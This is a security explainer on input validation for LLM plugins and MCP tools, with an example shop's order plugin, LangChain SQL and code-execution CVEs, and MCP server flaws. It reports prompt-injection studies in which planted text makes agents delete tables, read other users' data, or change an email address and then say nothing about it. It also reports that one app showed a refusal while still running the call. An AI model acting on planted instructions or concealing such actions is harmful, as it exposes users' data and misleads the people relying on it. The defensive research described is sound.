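The TypeScript SDK, by contrast, turns the message of any error in a tool into text for the model, according to Model Context Protocol's *Errors*. In the page's example, when the model asks for a note that doesn't exist, the tool replies with the identifiers of all the notes that do. This is a good way to help a model recover when there are only a handful of public notes. If the shop's developer copied the pattern, one wrong order number would return every other customer's order number.

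Even a carefully worded message can reveal whether a record exists. The Python documentation's example tool reports when no book with a given title is in the catalogue. That is fine for a bookshop, which wants people to know what it sells, but a tool that looks up customers by email address shouldn't do the same, because a stranger could find out who shops there. The shop's order plugin should give the same answer, in about the same time, whether an order doesn't exist or belongs to somebody else.

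### Comparing the remedies

A detailed error is safest when it repeats only what the caller could already read in the schema. For example, "The order number must be a whole number from 1 to 999,999" helps the model correct its call without revealing anything new to an attacker. The Agentic AI Foundation, which oversees MCP, describes a similar approach of checking the arguments against the schema, returning a named failure, and letting the model repair the call. The July 2026 revision allows schemas to express more complicated rules, such as conditions that link two fields, so developers can publish more of their rules in advance and refer to them in errors.

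This remedy does little for the shop's "request" field, because almost any input satisfies the published rules. When a request fails later, in the database or the PDF converter, the developer must either reveal some of what happened or leave the model without help. Typed parameters reduce this conflict because they let the plugin catch more mistakes before the input reaches any internal software.

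For failures that the schema can't explain, Flavio Copes' *Build a local TypeScript server* recommends generating a short incident ID, logging it with the real error, and returning only the ID and a general message. If a customer reports the problem, the developer can use the ID to find the error. Copes advises against ever returning a stack trace, an SQL statement, an environment value or another service's raw reply. The model can still receive practical advice, such as "temporarily unavailable, try again later".

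The *Error masking* guidance for GraphQL, a widely used query language for web services, makes the same recommendation and lists error codes that are safe to show. It also suggests returning a hash of the original message, a short code calculated from the text, so that developers can group similar errors. But identical messages produce identical hashes, so an attacker could learn a little by seeing when two inputs had caused the same failure. To prevent this, the server can keep the hash in its log and return only the random ID.

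Reference numbers hide the text of an error but not the fact that one occurred. In the earlier example, an attacker who would have read the table's name in one error may now need 38 questions to find it. The extra questions give the shop some time and a chance to notice the attack, which makes rate limits and alerts useful.

MCP requires servers to limit how often callers can use their tools. At ten calls a minute, an attacker guessing whole names would need nearly 20,000 years on average to find an eight-letter name. An attacker who could halve the possibilities with every call would need at most 38 calls, which would take under four minutes. A rate limit is therefore a much stronger defence against guessing than against this kind of search. A limit strict enough to stop the search might also annoy customers, and an attacker with several accounts could spread the calls among them.

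Alerts on repeated failures can catch what a rate limit allows through, if the server records enough. The security firm Bishop Fox notes that MCP doesn't define what servers should log, and says most record either nothing or just the tool's name and the time. With so little recorded, the shop couldn't tell a confused customer from someone testing the database, because the difference is in the arguments sent to the tool.

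The Python SDK logs a crash as an error but a deliberate "ToolError" only as routine information. A shop that keeps only warnings and errors would see the first attempts that crashed the handler, but miss an attacker who tested thousands of email addresses and received "no such customer" each time.

Counting failures will also raise false alarms, since models make mistakes. Cursor's three identical calls with the wrong year looked bad but were harmless. A model that understands its mistake will normally succeed after a few tries, whereas an attacker's search tends to produce a long run of slightly different arguments. Many of the attacker's calls may succeed, because a "yes" is as useful to them as a "no". The shop should therefore look for unusual runs of similar calls from one account as well as for failures. This requires storing the arguments, which may include customers' names and addresses,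 so the shop also needs to delete old entries and restrict who can read the log.

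## 2023 and 2024: SQL and program code accepted as plugin input

While OpenAI was running its plugin store, many developers were using open-source frameworks to connect language models to their own databases and servers. The most popular framework was LangChain, a library of components for building such applications. Some components gave the model as much freedom as a plugin can offer by running complete SQL queries or Python programs that the model wrote.

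### What developers gained

Suppose a visitor to a job site asks for the five best-paid jobs in London. With ordinary functions, the site's developer would need to have planned for a search by city, sorted by salary. With LangChain's SQLDatabaseChain, the developer only had to supply a database connection and pass on the question. Pedro, Carreira and colleagues (2023), in *From Prompt Injections to SQL Injection Attacks*, describe what the component then did:

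1. It sent the model the question, the structure of the database, and an instruction to act as an expert in PostgreSQL, the site's database software. The model wrote a query. LangChain made it stop there, because it would otherwise have gone on to invent the results.
2. LangChain ran the query on the database.
3. LangChain added the real results to the prompt, and the model wrote an answer for the visitor.

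This chatbot took about ten lines of code. Another component, the SQL agent, could run several queries in a row to answer harder questions.

Model-written programs offered similar freedom for calculations. Liu, Deng and colleagues (2023) explain in *Demystifying RCE Vulnerabilities in LLM-Integrated Apps* that a model might struggle to answer a maths problem directly, so the framework had it write code to solve the problem and then ran that code. Other components analysed spreadsheets in the same way.

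Developers took up these components quickly. *Prompt-to-SQL Injections in LLM-Integrated Web Applications* (Pedro, Coimbra and colleagues, 2025), a later version of their study, reports that a GitHub search found 559 repositories that mentioned SQLDatabaseChain and 454 that mentioned the function for creating an SQL agent.

### How a few extra words change a query

A plugin doesn't have to accept a whole query to be at risk. In OWASP's "advanced filter" scenario, it accepts only part of one. An SQL query selects rows with a WHERE clause, a condition that each returned row must meet. Suppose the shop lets the model write a filter for Ms O'Brien, who is customer 7, and she asks for her delivered orders:

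```sql
SELECT order_number, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 7 AND status = 'delivered'
```

The handler wrote everything up to "AND", and the model supplied the rest. This works as the developer intended. Ms O'Brien then asks for orders that are delivered or on their way, and the model writes a reasonable filter:

```sql
SELECT order_number, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = 7 AND status = 'delivered'
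   OR status = 'shipped'
```

SQL evaluates AND before OR, so the database returns Ms O'Brien's delivered orders and *every* customer's shipped orders. The extra condition changed the structure of the query, so the customer check no longer applied to all of it. Putting brackets around the filter would prevent this accident but not a deliberate attack, because an attacker's text can contain brackets too.

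A parameterised query, the repair for Ms O'Brien's apostrophe, also works here because it fixes the structure before any outside text arrives:

```sql
SELECT order_number, status FROM orders
WHERE customer_id = ? AND status = ?
```

The handler sends the database this text and, separately, a value for each question mark. If the second value is "delivered OR shipped", the database looks for an order whose status is literally that phrase and finds none. To support two statuses, the developer writes a query with two status placeholders.

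A placeholder in a parameterised query can stand for a value but not for a condition, a column name or a whole query. Parameterised queries therefore can't protect an "advanced filter" field as it stands, and they don't help when the model writes the entire query. In the 2025 version of their study, Pedro and colleagues point out that conventional tools for detecting SQL injection look for outside text inserted into a query template. A model can write a harmful query without a template, which leaves no inserted text for these tools to detect.

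### Testing chatbots that write SQL

Pedro and colleagues built a small job site with a LangChain chatbot to see what an attacker could do. The chatbot's database account could read and change every table, so the model was the only safeguard. They tried seven attacks on GPT-3.5, running each 30 times:

| Setting | What the attacker tried to do | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| No restrictions in the prompt | Delete a table, change a record, or copy out a table | 100% |
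| Prompt forbids changes to data | Delete a table anyway | 100% |
| Prompt forbids reading other users' data | Read another user's data anyway | 100% |
| Attacker plants text in a job advert | Make the chatbot give other users a false answer | 100% with the single-query chatbot, 60% with the agent |
| Attacker plants text in a job advert | Make the chatbot change another user's email address | 100% with the agent |

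The researchers chose these seven as representative examples after trying many others. The rates therefore show that these attacks kept working when repeated, not that most attempts would succeed.

The instructions in the prompt had some effect. When the researchers forbade changes to the data, the model refused a simple request to delete a table but complied with a more elaborate one. They also told the model to return only the current user's data. When user 1 asked for user 2's email address, the model wrote a query for someone who was both user 1 and user 2, which returned nothing. But it provided the address when user 1 claimed to be user 2.

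The email attack is the most worrying because the attacker never used the chatbot. They posted a job advert containing instructions, and a visitor later asked about available jobs. The agent read the advert, changed a third person's email address, and answered the visitor's question without mentioning the change. On many sites, an attacker who controls the email address on an account can reset the account's password.

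The researchers then tried seven models. Guanaco and Tulu, two openly available models, were too unreliable to run the agent. Nearly every attack worked on the other five: GPT-3.5, GPT-4, PaLM 2, Llama 2 and Vicuna. PaLM 2 and Llama 2 changed the email address but then mentioned it in the answer or got stuck repeating the change. GPT-4 was the hardest to manipulate and resisted the email attack in 2023, but the attack succeeded in the later version of the study.

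For that version, Pedro and colleagues also hired two security analysts to attack five open-source applications on isolated local copies. Each analyst had up to three hours per application, and they found weaknesses in all five. Two design choices limited the attacks. Dataherald's own code blocked any query that changed data, which prevented attacks that relied on such changes. Na2SQL ran exactly one query per question, so planted text in the results couldn't trigger a second.

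The attacks did so much damage because the database account had unrestricted permissions, which the researchers had deliberately given it to test the model alone. This is the study's main lesson, and it doesn't depend on the model, although all of the models tested are now old and the strongest current ones are harder to fool.

### Tracing a chat message to running code

SQL injection can expose or destroy a database. If a plugin runs Python on the application's server, an attacker may be able to take over the server through remote code execution (RCE).

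Liu and colleagues built a tool called LLMSmith to find such flaws in frameworks. They looked for functions that take a user's input, involve a language model, and run code from either the input or the model's reply. LLMSmith starts at a sink such as Python's "exec", which runs text as code, and traces function calls backwards until it reaches a function that application developers would use directly. This is quick because the tool can ignore most of the framework's files. LLMSmith doesn't trace data, so the researchers checked by hand whether a user's text could reach the sink.

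LLMSmith found 51 routes in 11 frameworks, and the researchers could use 44 of them to run code of their choice. They counted 20 separate vulnerabilities, 19 that allowed code execution and one that allowed reading and writing files. The frameworks' developers confirmed 17 of the vulnerabilities. These were not subtle bugs, since the frameworks answered questions by running untrusted code and most routes were short, averaging two to six steps depending on the framework.

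The researchers then tested 51 applications that seemed likely to use such frameworks. A model can make up a plausible result without running anything, so they first asked for calculations, such as cryptographic hashes, that it couldn't do without running code. Twenty applications returned correct results. The researchers ran their own commands on 16 applications and injected SQL into one more. On 14 they could gain lasting control of the server, and on four of those they could get full administrator rights.

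These results don't show how common the problem was among all applications, because the researchers looked for ones that were likely to be vulnerable. They broke into 14 of the 24 applications whose source code was public and three of the 27 whose code was not. They attribute the difference to attackers being able to read public code. That probably helped, but the researchers had also selected the public applications for calling functions they already knew were vulnerable, while nine of the others couldn't run code at all.

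Of the 34 applications that survived, 13 did so because they were malfunctioning and 10 because they could not run code. Only two had deliberate protection around code execution.

### Two flaws in LangChain

LangChain's LLMMathChain answered maths questions by having the model write Python and running it. According to MITRE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), the official entry for the flaw, prompt injection could make versions up to 0.0.131 run arbitrary code. INCIBE's *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), from Spain's national cybersecurity institute, gives the flaw a severity score of 9.8 out of 10.

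NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes how slowly the fix arrived. Somebody reported the problem publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. NVIDIA's security testers had also found it, and they requested a CVE number at the end of March because LangChain had not yet dealt with it. LangChain version 0.0.141 blocked the testers' attack by replacing the Python interpreter with NumExpr, a library meant only to evaluate numerical expressions. A maths plugin needs little more than that, so users lost very little.

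The official entry and NVIDIA's account differ on the versions between 0.0.131 and 0.0.141. Version 0.0.131 was probably the newest release when MITRE wrote the entry. A developer who relied on the entry might have upgraded to 0.0.132 and wrongly believed the application was safe.

The second flaw was in SQLDatabaseChain, the component Pedro and colleagues attacked. NVD's *CVE-2023-36189*, an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, describes an SQL injection flaw in LangChain before version 0.0.247 that could expose sensitive information. It links to a patch and gives the flaw a severity score of 7.5. That score is for an attacker who can read data but not alter it, yet Pedro and colleagues changed records and deleted tables through the same component. The real severity depended on what each application's database account was allowed to do.

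NVIDIA reported an SQL injection flaw in this component to LangChain in April 2023, and the flaw has its own identifier, CVE-2023-32785. LangChain eventually removed the affected components from its core library, and NVIDIA directs readers to LangChain's announcement of a separate "experimental" package. Fewer developers will now use the risky code without thinking, but those who still want a model to write SQL face the same problem with either package.

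### Which defences held

The defences of the period differ most in what enforces them. An attacker who can influence a model may be able to make it break a rule, but a database configured to block table deletion will block it however the request is worded.

| Defence | Enforced by | What it stopped | What it left open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Instructions in the prompt | The model | Simple requests | More elaborate requests and planted text |
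| A second model that inspects query results | Another model | Planted text it recognised | Planted text it missed, and harmful queries that had already run |
| Keyword filter on code | Ordinary code | Obvious attempts | The same action written another way |
| Check that allows only reading queries | Ordinary code | Changes to data | Reading other people's data |
| Restricted database account | The database | Anything the account may not do | Everything it may do |
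| Query rewriting | Ordinary code | Reading other users' rows | Tables the developer forgot to list |
| Isolated execution | The operating system or browser | Access to the application's server | Whatever is inside the isolated area |

Pedro and colleagues had a separate model look for planted instructions in the database's results before the chatbot saw them. Their best version caught 99.55% of 1,120 malicious prompts, missing about five, and raised no false alarms on 150 harmless results. However, many of the prompts were machine-made variations on the analysts' attacks, and none came from someone trying to get past this model. The researchers call it a partial defence because it is also a language model, so an attacker might fool it too.

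PandasAI, a data analysis framework, relied on a keyword filter to restrict the words and functions that model-written code could use. Liu and colleagues got around the filter because Python offers many ways to do the same thing. They also bypassed a fix in LlamaIndex, another popular framework, through a third-party library. A keyword filter runs outside the model, so an attacker can't disable it with a prompt, but its list of forbidden code will almost certainly be incomplete.

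A check that permits only SELECT, SQL's command for reading data, is stronger because it lists what is allowed. But in PostgreSQL, for example, a SELECT query can call a function that changes data, so the shop should combine the check with a restricted account.

Pedro and colleagues recommend giving the application two database connections, one with full rights for its ordinary work and a read-only one for the chatbot. This adds almost no delay, and in their tests it stopped every attack that needed to change data, including the planted job advert that had changed an email address. A similar advert could still make the agent read private data.

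The read-only restriction should apply to the database account itself. Some tools connect with a powerful account and only set the connection to read-only mode. SQL has commands that end a transaction or change such settings, so a query may be able to turn that mode off.

PostgreSQL, the database the researchers used, can limit an account to certain columns or rows, although they describe database permissions as applying only to whole tables, which would make them too coarse to protect one customer's orders from another. A shop can use row limits to provide this protection, as long as the application, not the model, supplies the customer's identity to the database.

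**Query rewriting.** The researchers' own answer to unauthorised reading was to alter the model's query before running it. If the model asks for every address in the "orders" table, the program replaces the table's name with a smaller query:

```sql
SELECT address FROM (
  SELECT * FROM orders WHERE customer_id = 7
) AS own_orders
```

The database runs the inner query first, so the model's query can read only Ms O'Brien's orders. Rewriting the query took 1.87 milliseconds on average. The protection depends on the developer listing every sensitive table and on the program recognising every way of referring to one.

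For small amounts of data, the application can avoid the query by putting the customer's own details in the prompt before the conversation starts. This makes each prompt longer and therefore more expensive.

**Isolated execution.** Auto-GPT, an early agent framework, ran each piece of code in a separate container, which kept the code away from the host's files. LLMSmith found two routes to code execution there but no exploitable vulnerability, though other researchers had earlier found a way out of the container (CVE-2023-37273). The two protected applications in the study ran the model's code in the user's own browser, so an attacker's malicious code would run on the attacker's machine, not the server. This approach was slow to load the first time and supported fewer libraries, which may explain why so few developers used it.

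### Query-writing tools since 2024

In 2024 the security firm JFrog found the same mistake in a newer product, Vanna.AI, a library that turns questions into SQL. An attacker could use prompts to run code through the library. JFrog's *When Prompts Go Rogue* explains that the flaw has two CVE numbers because Tong Liu, the lead author of the LLMSmith study, discovered it independently. Restricting Vanna's database account would not have prevented the attack, because the code ran on the application's server.

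MCP then made it easy to connect a database to any AI application. Shi and colleagues collected 53 disclosed vulnerabilities in MCP servers up to February 2026. Two were SQL injection, and 27 were command injection, in which text reaches the operating system's shell. The low number of SQL flaws isn't surprising, because about 7% of the tools they examined had database access.

The number may also be low because of how people define the flaw. A tool meant to accept any SQL, like one meant to run any code, is working as intended when it runs a harmful query, so people may not report a vulnerability. An SQL tool can still expose a whole database if its account has too many permissions.

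Researchers were still studying the problem in 2026. *From Prompt Injection to Web Exploitation* (2026) covers attacks on web applications, including SQL injection through a model, and notes that the attacker can give instructions in plain language without writing SQL. *Towards Demystifying and Repairing LLM-in-the-Loop Vulnerabilities* (2026) collects 116 vulnerabilities from systems built around language models to test how well models can repair them.

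Pedro and colleagues give the most direct current advice in the 2025 version of their study, where they recommend that developers use parameterised queries or APIs instead of letting the model write SQL. NVIDIA similarly recommends limiting the number of actions a plugin can perform. An email plugin, for instance, might take a message's ID and a named operation such as "reply". The shop could easily follow this advice, because customers ask only a few kinds of question about their orders and a developer can write a query for each.

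It would suit the shop's analysts less well, because they may want to ask questions that nobody has thought of yet, which was the attraction of model-written SQL. For such tools, Pedro and colleagues recommend combining an account with the fewest possible rights, query checking and rewriting, and separate storage for sensitive data that the model can't reach. An analyst rarely needs customers' names and addresses to find out which products sell best, so the shop could give the tool a copy of the sales data without those details.

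NVIDIA proposes a stricter rule, under which each call should run with the lowest privilege level held by anyone whose text is in the prompt. If the shop's assistant has read a product review by a stranger, it should have no more access than that stranger. This would prevent a planted review from exposing Ms O'Brien's orders, but it would also stop the assistant from looking up her order after reading the review. The shop could avoid the conflict by handling reviews and orders in separate conversations.

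## How typed and range-checked parameters narrow the input

If a developer replaces the shop's "request" field with separate fields, the model has to fill them in correctly. Models often got this wrong in early 2023, which probably gave developers another reason to accept plain text. AI companies have since made it much easier to get well-formed arguments from a model, but the plugin still has to check what it receives.

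### From prose to schemas

Early agents often used a pattern called ReAct, in which the model wrote its reasoning and its chosen action as ordinary text. The application searched this text for a line such as "Action: look up order 4417" and passed the text after "Action:" to a tool. If the model worded the line differently, the search could fail.

On 13 June 2023, OpenAI added a more structured version, called function calling, to its API. Developers described their functions in JSON Schema, and two newly trained models could reply with a function's name and its arguments in JSON. In *OpenAI*, a short blog post from the same day, Willison (2023) recognised this as an implementation of ReAct.

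OpenAI's *Function calling and other API updates* (2023) gives examples of both a typed call and a free-form one. For the question "Who are my top ten customers this month?", the model calls a function with a start date, an end date and a whole-number limit. For a question about how many orders a company placed, it calls a function with a single text field containing an SQL query. Function calling therefore allowed narrow fields but did not discourage open ones. Even the narrower function declares its dates as plain text, so its handler would still have to check that they were dates.

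The models didn't always follow the schema either. In the post *OpenAI*, Willison (2024) recalls that their output usually matched it but could be invalid JSON. In OpenAI's test of complicated schemas, one of the original function-calling models scored below 40%.

OpenAI introduced a fix called Structured Outputs in August 2024. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024), better training raised the score to 93%, and a technique called constrained decoding raised it to 100%. Open-source tools such as jsonformer could already do something similar for models that developers ran themselves.

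MCP tools declare their parameters in an object called "inputSchema". The standard's older definition of this object allowed a type, a list of properties and a list of required properties. A developer could limit each property separately, but couldn't write a rule connecting them. The newer definition allows such rules. A Model Context Protocol proposal gives the example of a tool that needs either an ID or a name. According to the same proposal, older applications may be unable to validate a schema that uses the new keywords, so a server can't rely on them to enforce these rules.

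### How constrained decoding works

A language model generates text one token at a time. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding removes some tokens before the software picks.

Let $V$ be the set of tokens that could come next without breaking the schema, and let $p(t)$ be the model's probability for token $t$. The software sets the probability of every token outside $V$ to zero and scales up the others so that they add up to 1:

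$$p'(t) = \frac{p(t)}{\sum_{s \in V} p(s)} \quad \text{for } t \in V$$

Suppose the shop's plugin has a field called "action" that accepts only "look_up", "change_address" or "refund". Once the model has written "re", only tokens that continue "refund" are valid. The model can't write "report" or "remove", even if a planted product review contains instructions to do so.

The set $V$ changes after every token. In OpenAI's example, an opening curly bracket is valid at the start of the output but not halfway through a field's name. OpenAI therefore converts the schema into a grammar, a set of rules for building valid output, and checks it after each token. At launch, the conversion usually took less than ten seconds the first time a developer used a schema, and up to a minute if the schema was complicated. OpenAI chose a type of grammar that can match brackets nested to any depth, which some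 simpler methods can't do. A simpler method would work for the shop's schema because it is flat.

A grammar can also express a range. For example, it can define a whole number from 1 to 999,999 as a digit from 1 to 9 followed by up to five more digits. But Structured Outputs supports only part of JSON Schema, so developers need to check which of their limits the provider enforces.

Constrained decoding controls the form of an argument, but OpenAI warns that the value can still be wrong. Constrained decoding could even turn a request the plugin can't handle into a different one that it can. If a customer asks to cancel an order, a model that has already begun a call must choose one of the plugin's three allowed actions, and "refund" may be the most likely. The developer should tell the model to answer such requests without calling the plugin.

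The schema may also be looser than the developer intended. OpenAI's announcement includes a database tool with fixed lists for the table, the columns to return and the comparison operators, but the column used in a search condition can be any text. Strict mode would enforce this schema and still leave that field open. A handler that pasted the text into its SQL would have the same problem as OWASP's "advanced filter". The shop could avoid this by using the fixed list of columns for search conditions too.

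### Why the server has to check again

Constrained decoding runs in the model provider's software. A script that calls the plugin directly bypasses it, so the script can send a refund of minus one cent or put a paragraph in the order-number field. The survey of remote servers found that many MCP servers accept calls from anyone who can reach them.

Arguments from a model can break the schema too, even in OpenAI's strict mode, which is meant to guarantee that they match it. According to OpenAI, the output may stop early at a length limit, and at launch the guarantee didn't cover parallel function calls. An MCP server usually can't tell whether the client application has turned strict mode on.

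AWS, Amazon's cloud computing business, therefore recommends checking the arguments' types, ranges, lengths and patterns again before the handler does any work. This check can also cover rules that connect several fields or depend on information the model doesn't have. For example, the shop's handler can look up what a customer paid and reject a larger refund.

AWS describes a further check at a gateway, a program that relays calls to the tool. The gateway can enforce business rules such as a maximum payment, and a company with many tools can manage its rules there in one place. The check helps only if every call has to go through the gateway, so the shop would also need to block direct connections to the plugin.

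The handler needs code that checks each value at run time, because type declarations in its source code don't do this by themselves. A TypeScript developer can declare that an order number is a number, but the compiler removes the declaration before the program runs, so the handler will still receive text if a caller sends it. Python also ignores type declarations at run time unless a library enforces them.

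### The order plugin with three fields

The shop could replace "request" with this schema:

```json
{
  "type": "object",
  "properties": {
    "order_number": {
      "type": "integer", "minimum": 1, "maximum": 999999
    },
    "action": {
      "type": "string",
      "enum": ["look_up", "change_address", "refund"]
    },
    "refund_cents": {
      "type": "integer", "minimum": 0, "maximum": 5000
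    }
  },
  "required": ["order_number", "action", "refund_cents"],
  "additionalProperties": false
}
```

When Ms O'Brien asks about order 4417, the model sends the number 4417, the action "look_up" and a refund of 0. Her name doesn't appear in the call, so its apostrophe can't break anything. If she asks for a 12-dollar refund, the model sends the action "refund" and 1,200 cents. A request for 60 dollars fails the range check, and the shop can pass it to an employee.

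The schema has no field for a new address. For "change_address", the handler sends the customer a link to a form on the shop's website, where she logs in and types the address. The address is still free text, which the website has to handle safely, but it no longer passes through the model.

The number of possible calls is now small enough to calculate. There are 999,999 order numbers, three actions and 5,001 refund amounts, which makes

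$$999{,}999 \times 3 \times 5{,}001 = 15{,}002{,}984{,}997$$

combinations. This can also be expressed in bits, where each bit is one yes-or-no choice:

$$\log_2(15{,}002{,}984{,}997) \approx 33.8$$

By comparison, a text field of 200 characters, each one of the 95 printable characters on an English keyboard, has $95^{200}$ possible values, or

$$200 \times \log_2(95) \approx 1{,}314 \text{ bits}.$$

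Some of the 15 billion combinations make no sense, such as looking up an order with a refund of 700 cents. The handler can require an amount of zero for the other two actions and at least one cent for a refund. That leaves $1 + 1 + 5{,}000$ valid pairs of action and amount for each order number:

| Input | Possible values | Bits |
|---|---|---|
| Three typed fields | About 15 billion | 33.8 |
| The same fields, with an amount only for refunds | About 5 billion | 32.2 |
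| 200 printable characters | About $3.5 \times 10^{395}$ | 1,314 |

These figures count possible inputs and don't measure danger. A field with the two settings "keep" and "delete everything" has only one bit, but could destroy all the shop's records. A product search box that accepts 200 characters can be quite safe if the handler sends the text to the database as a parameter. So although the typed plugin has about a thirty-ninth as many bits, it isn't necessarily about 39 times safer.

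A small set of permitted inputs is useful mainly because a developer can reason about it. They can test each action with the lowest and highest permitted values, the values just outside those limits, and a few inputs of the wrong type. They can also see from the schema that a numeric parameter cannot contain a quotation mark, a file path or a web address.

The limits apply to each call separately. A cap of 5,000 cents limits the loss from one mistaken refund to 50 dollars, but a hundred of them could cost the shop 5,000 dollars. To limit the total, the handler has to record earlier refunds. It also has to check who owns the order, because a neighbour's order number would pass the type and range checks just as Ms O'Brien's does.

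### What each constraint stops

The order plugin restricts input by type, range and fixed list, and it rejects undeclared fields. Length limits and patterns are useful for fields that must contain text, such as a courier's tracking code.

| Constraint | Example | What it stops | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type | The order number is a whole number | Text, including queries, commands and paths | Negative or enormous numbers |
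| Range | A refund is from 0 to 5,000 cents | Negative and excessive refunds | A wrong amount within the range |
| Length | A tracking code has at most 20 characters | Very long inputs that waste memory or money | Short attacks |
| Pattern | A tracking code has two letters, then nine digits | Punctuation and other unexpected characters | A well-formed code for the wrong parcel |
| Fixed list | The action is one of three words | Every other action | The wrong choice from the list |
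| No undeclared fields | The call has only the three named fields | Extra settings that the handler might use | Bad values in the declared fields |

A length limit is the weakest of these against hostile text, because the single apostrophe in Ms O'Brien's name was enough to break the shop's query. A fixed list is much stronger because the developer has considered every value on it.

In JSON Schema, "minimum" applies only to numbers, so a field with a minimum but no declared type will also accept text. A "pattern" can match anywhere in the text unless the developer ties it to the beginning and the end, so a pattern meant to require digits may accept a long sentence that contains one. Many validators don't enforce the "format" keyword, which can describe a value as a date or an email address, unless the developer turns on checking.

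Undeclared fields matter when a handler copies everything it receives. If the shop's handler updates an order by saving every field in the call, a caller might add a "price" field, and the handler would save that too. JSON Schema allows undeclared fields by default, and few developers seem to change this. Santos-Grueiro and Romero-Ruiz (2026), in *Oops!... I Parsed It Again*, examined 5,778 tools on 106 MCP servers, most of which were among the most-used servers in a public registry. Every tool's schema accepted undeclared fields. A handler that reads only the fields it knows will ignore the rest, so not every tool is vulnerable, but forbidding undeclared fields in the schema is usually easy.

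A flaw in github-kanban-mcp-server, which manages tasks on GitHub, shows how much difference a constraint can make within a single line of code. OSV's *GHSA-6jx8-rcjx-vmwf* (2025), an entry in a public vulnerability database, includes the code. When a user adds a comment and changes a task's status, the handler builds a shell command from three arguments:

- **The new status.** The handler writes "close" if the argument is "closed" and "reopen" if it is anything else. The caller's own text never reaches the shell.
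- **The issue number.** GitHub numbers its issues with whole numbers, but the handler declares this argument as text and inserts it into the command without checking it.
- **The repository's name.** The handler inserts this text unchecked too.

The status is safe because the handler chooses between two words that the developer wrote. Requiring a whole number would also have made the issue number safe. The repository's name has to remain text, so it needs either a strict pattern or a way of starting the program that keeps its arguments separate from the command. OSV recommends the second approach for the whole command.

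### Adding a typed layer behind free text

Sometimes a plugin has to keep its text field, perhaps because other companies' applications already use it. For such cases OWASP recommends its second layer of typed calls, which parses a request and validates the result. OWASP doesn't explain how to build one, but the shop could do it like this:

1. The handler receives the text "refund 1200 cents on order 4417".
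2. A parser tries to match the whole text to one of three permitted calls: look up an order, change its address, or refund an amount.
3. The handler checks the order number and the amount against the same limits as before.
4. If the text doesn't match or a value is out of range, the handler rejects the request and explains which forms it accepts.
5. Otherwise, the handler runs the typed call and doesn't use the original text again.

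The last step is easy to get wrong, because the original text can still reach a sink if the handler also puts it into a database search or the name of a PDF invoice. The parser should also match the whole request. A parser that takes only the first number might cause a refund of order 4417 when the customer had written "not 4417, I meant 4418".

The parser can be ordinary code that accepts a few fixed phrasings. Such a strict format would frustrate customers, but the caller is normally a model, which can follow a documented format and correct itself after an error. Ordinary code is also predictable and easy to test.

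The shop could instead parse requests with a second model, using constrained decoding to make it produce one of the three calls. This would handle many more phrasings. But hostile text might cause the second model to output a refund call when the customer only asked for an update, so the handler would have to treat the model's output as untrusted. A second model is probably not worth the trouble for a plugin with three simple functions.

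A typed layer could also make the "advanced filter" safer. The parser would turn the filter into a list of conditions, each with a column and a comparison from fixed lists, plus a value. The handler would write the SQL itself, using placeholders for the values, and add the condition that limits the results to the current customer. Users could still combine conditions in ways the developer hadn't planned, but they couldn't change the customer check.

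### A project number that could be any text

The MCP server lanhu-mcp has a tool for managing messages about a project. The tool's schema declares the "url" parameter as text. The handler extracts a project number from the URL and uses it to build a file path.

Sun and colleagues found that the handler never checked whether the project number was a number. An attacker could supply text that made the path lead out of the project's folder and read other files on the server, a flaw called path traversal.

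Checking the call against the schema wouldn't have helped, because the schema specified text, which is what the attacker would supply. The developer expected a number, but neither the schema nor the handler enforced this. The tool could have a separate whole-number field for the project, which would also indicate to the model what to send. If users need to paste web addresses, the handler could extract the project number and reject anything other than digits. Either change would have blocked this attack.

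In the researchers' test, the model made the flaw harder to find by replacing a suspicious value with an ordinary project number, apparently because such addresses normally contain one. Their automated tool needed five rounds of attempts to get a harmful value through and read a file. A developer who tested lanhu-mcp only by chatting with the model might have seen only valid numbers and concluded that the handler was safe. It is better to test the handler directly with values that a well-behaved model would never send.

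### A command field that accepted any string

Another server, command-executor-mcp-server, is supposed to let a model run only system commands that its operator has approved. According to NVD's *CVE-2026-7593* (2026), an entry in the US government's vulnerability database, the "execute_command" function in versions up to 0.1.0 had a serious flaw that allowed attackers to inject operating-system commands. The exploit was public, according to the entry, and the project had not responded to an early report.

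The source code on Glama's *execute_command*, a page in a directory of MCP servers, includes a schema with one required field, "command", of type "string". The field has no fixed list of allowed values, pattern or length limit, so it accepts any text. The official record doesn't mention the schema.

The handler had a list of approved commands but checked only the first word of the text against it. *Sunwood-ai-labs command-executor-mcp-server 0.1.0 Command Injection* (_Eternity_, 2026), the report that led to the CVE, explains that the handler then passed the entire text to a shell. An attacker could add further commands after the first word and take over the computer.

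The developer was right to use a fixed list, but applied it to only part of the input. Moving the list into the schema would make the available commands visible to the model and leave no room for extra text. This would be enough for commands that take no arguments, but a command that lists the files in a folder also needs a field for the folder, with its own checks.

Error messages also help an attacker. When the handler rejects a command, it returns the complete list of approved ones, and when a command fails, it returns the raw error.

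OSV's *CVE-2026-7593* (2026), last modified in August 2026, lists no fixed version. Both databases show a medium severity score of 5.5 out of 10 from the vulnerability service VulDB. That seems low for a flaw that could give an attacker control of the computer. The similar flaw in github-kanban-mcp-server, which the same GitHub account published, scored 8.9.

### Who checks the arguments in practice

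An MCP call passes through at least two programs that could check it, the application and the server. Li and Gao (2025), in *A First Look at the Security Issues in the Model Context Protocol*, tested how four desktop applications handled a model's arguments. They set up a malicious tool and used its description to tell the model to replace the recipient of any email. They ran each test five times for every combination of application and model, which was enough to show that the attack was possible but not to estimate how often it would succeed in general use.

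| Application | What it did with the model's arguments |
|---|---|
| Cursor | Forwarded them without further checks |
| Windsurf | Forwarded them without further checks |
| Cline | Forwarded them without further checks |
| Claude Desktop | Sometimes blocked the call, and sometimes displayed a refusal but ran the call anyway |

A type check wouldn't have caught this attack, because the attacker's email address was valid. The test shows that the applications didn't verify what the user wanted, but it is weaker evidence about whether they would have caught an out-of-range number. Li and Gao also found that none of the four applications checked whether a tool still existed before trying to call it, which is a reason to doubt that they carefully enforced ranges. The data is from mid-2025, so the applications may have improved since then.

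By default, the applications ask the user to confirm each call, though users can turn this off. Confirmation is a weak safeguard if the user can't easily see the arguments. All the applications except Cline hid the details behind a short summary, so a user could see that an email had gone out without noticing that it had gone to the wrong person.

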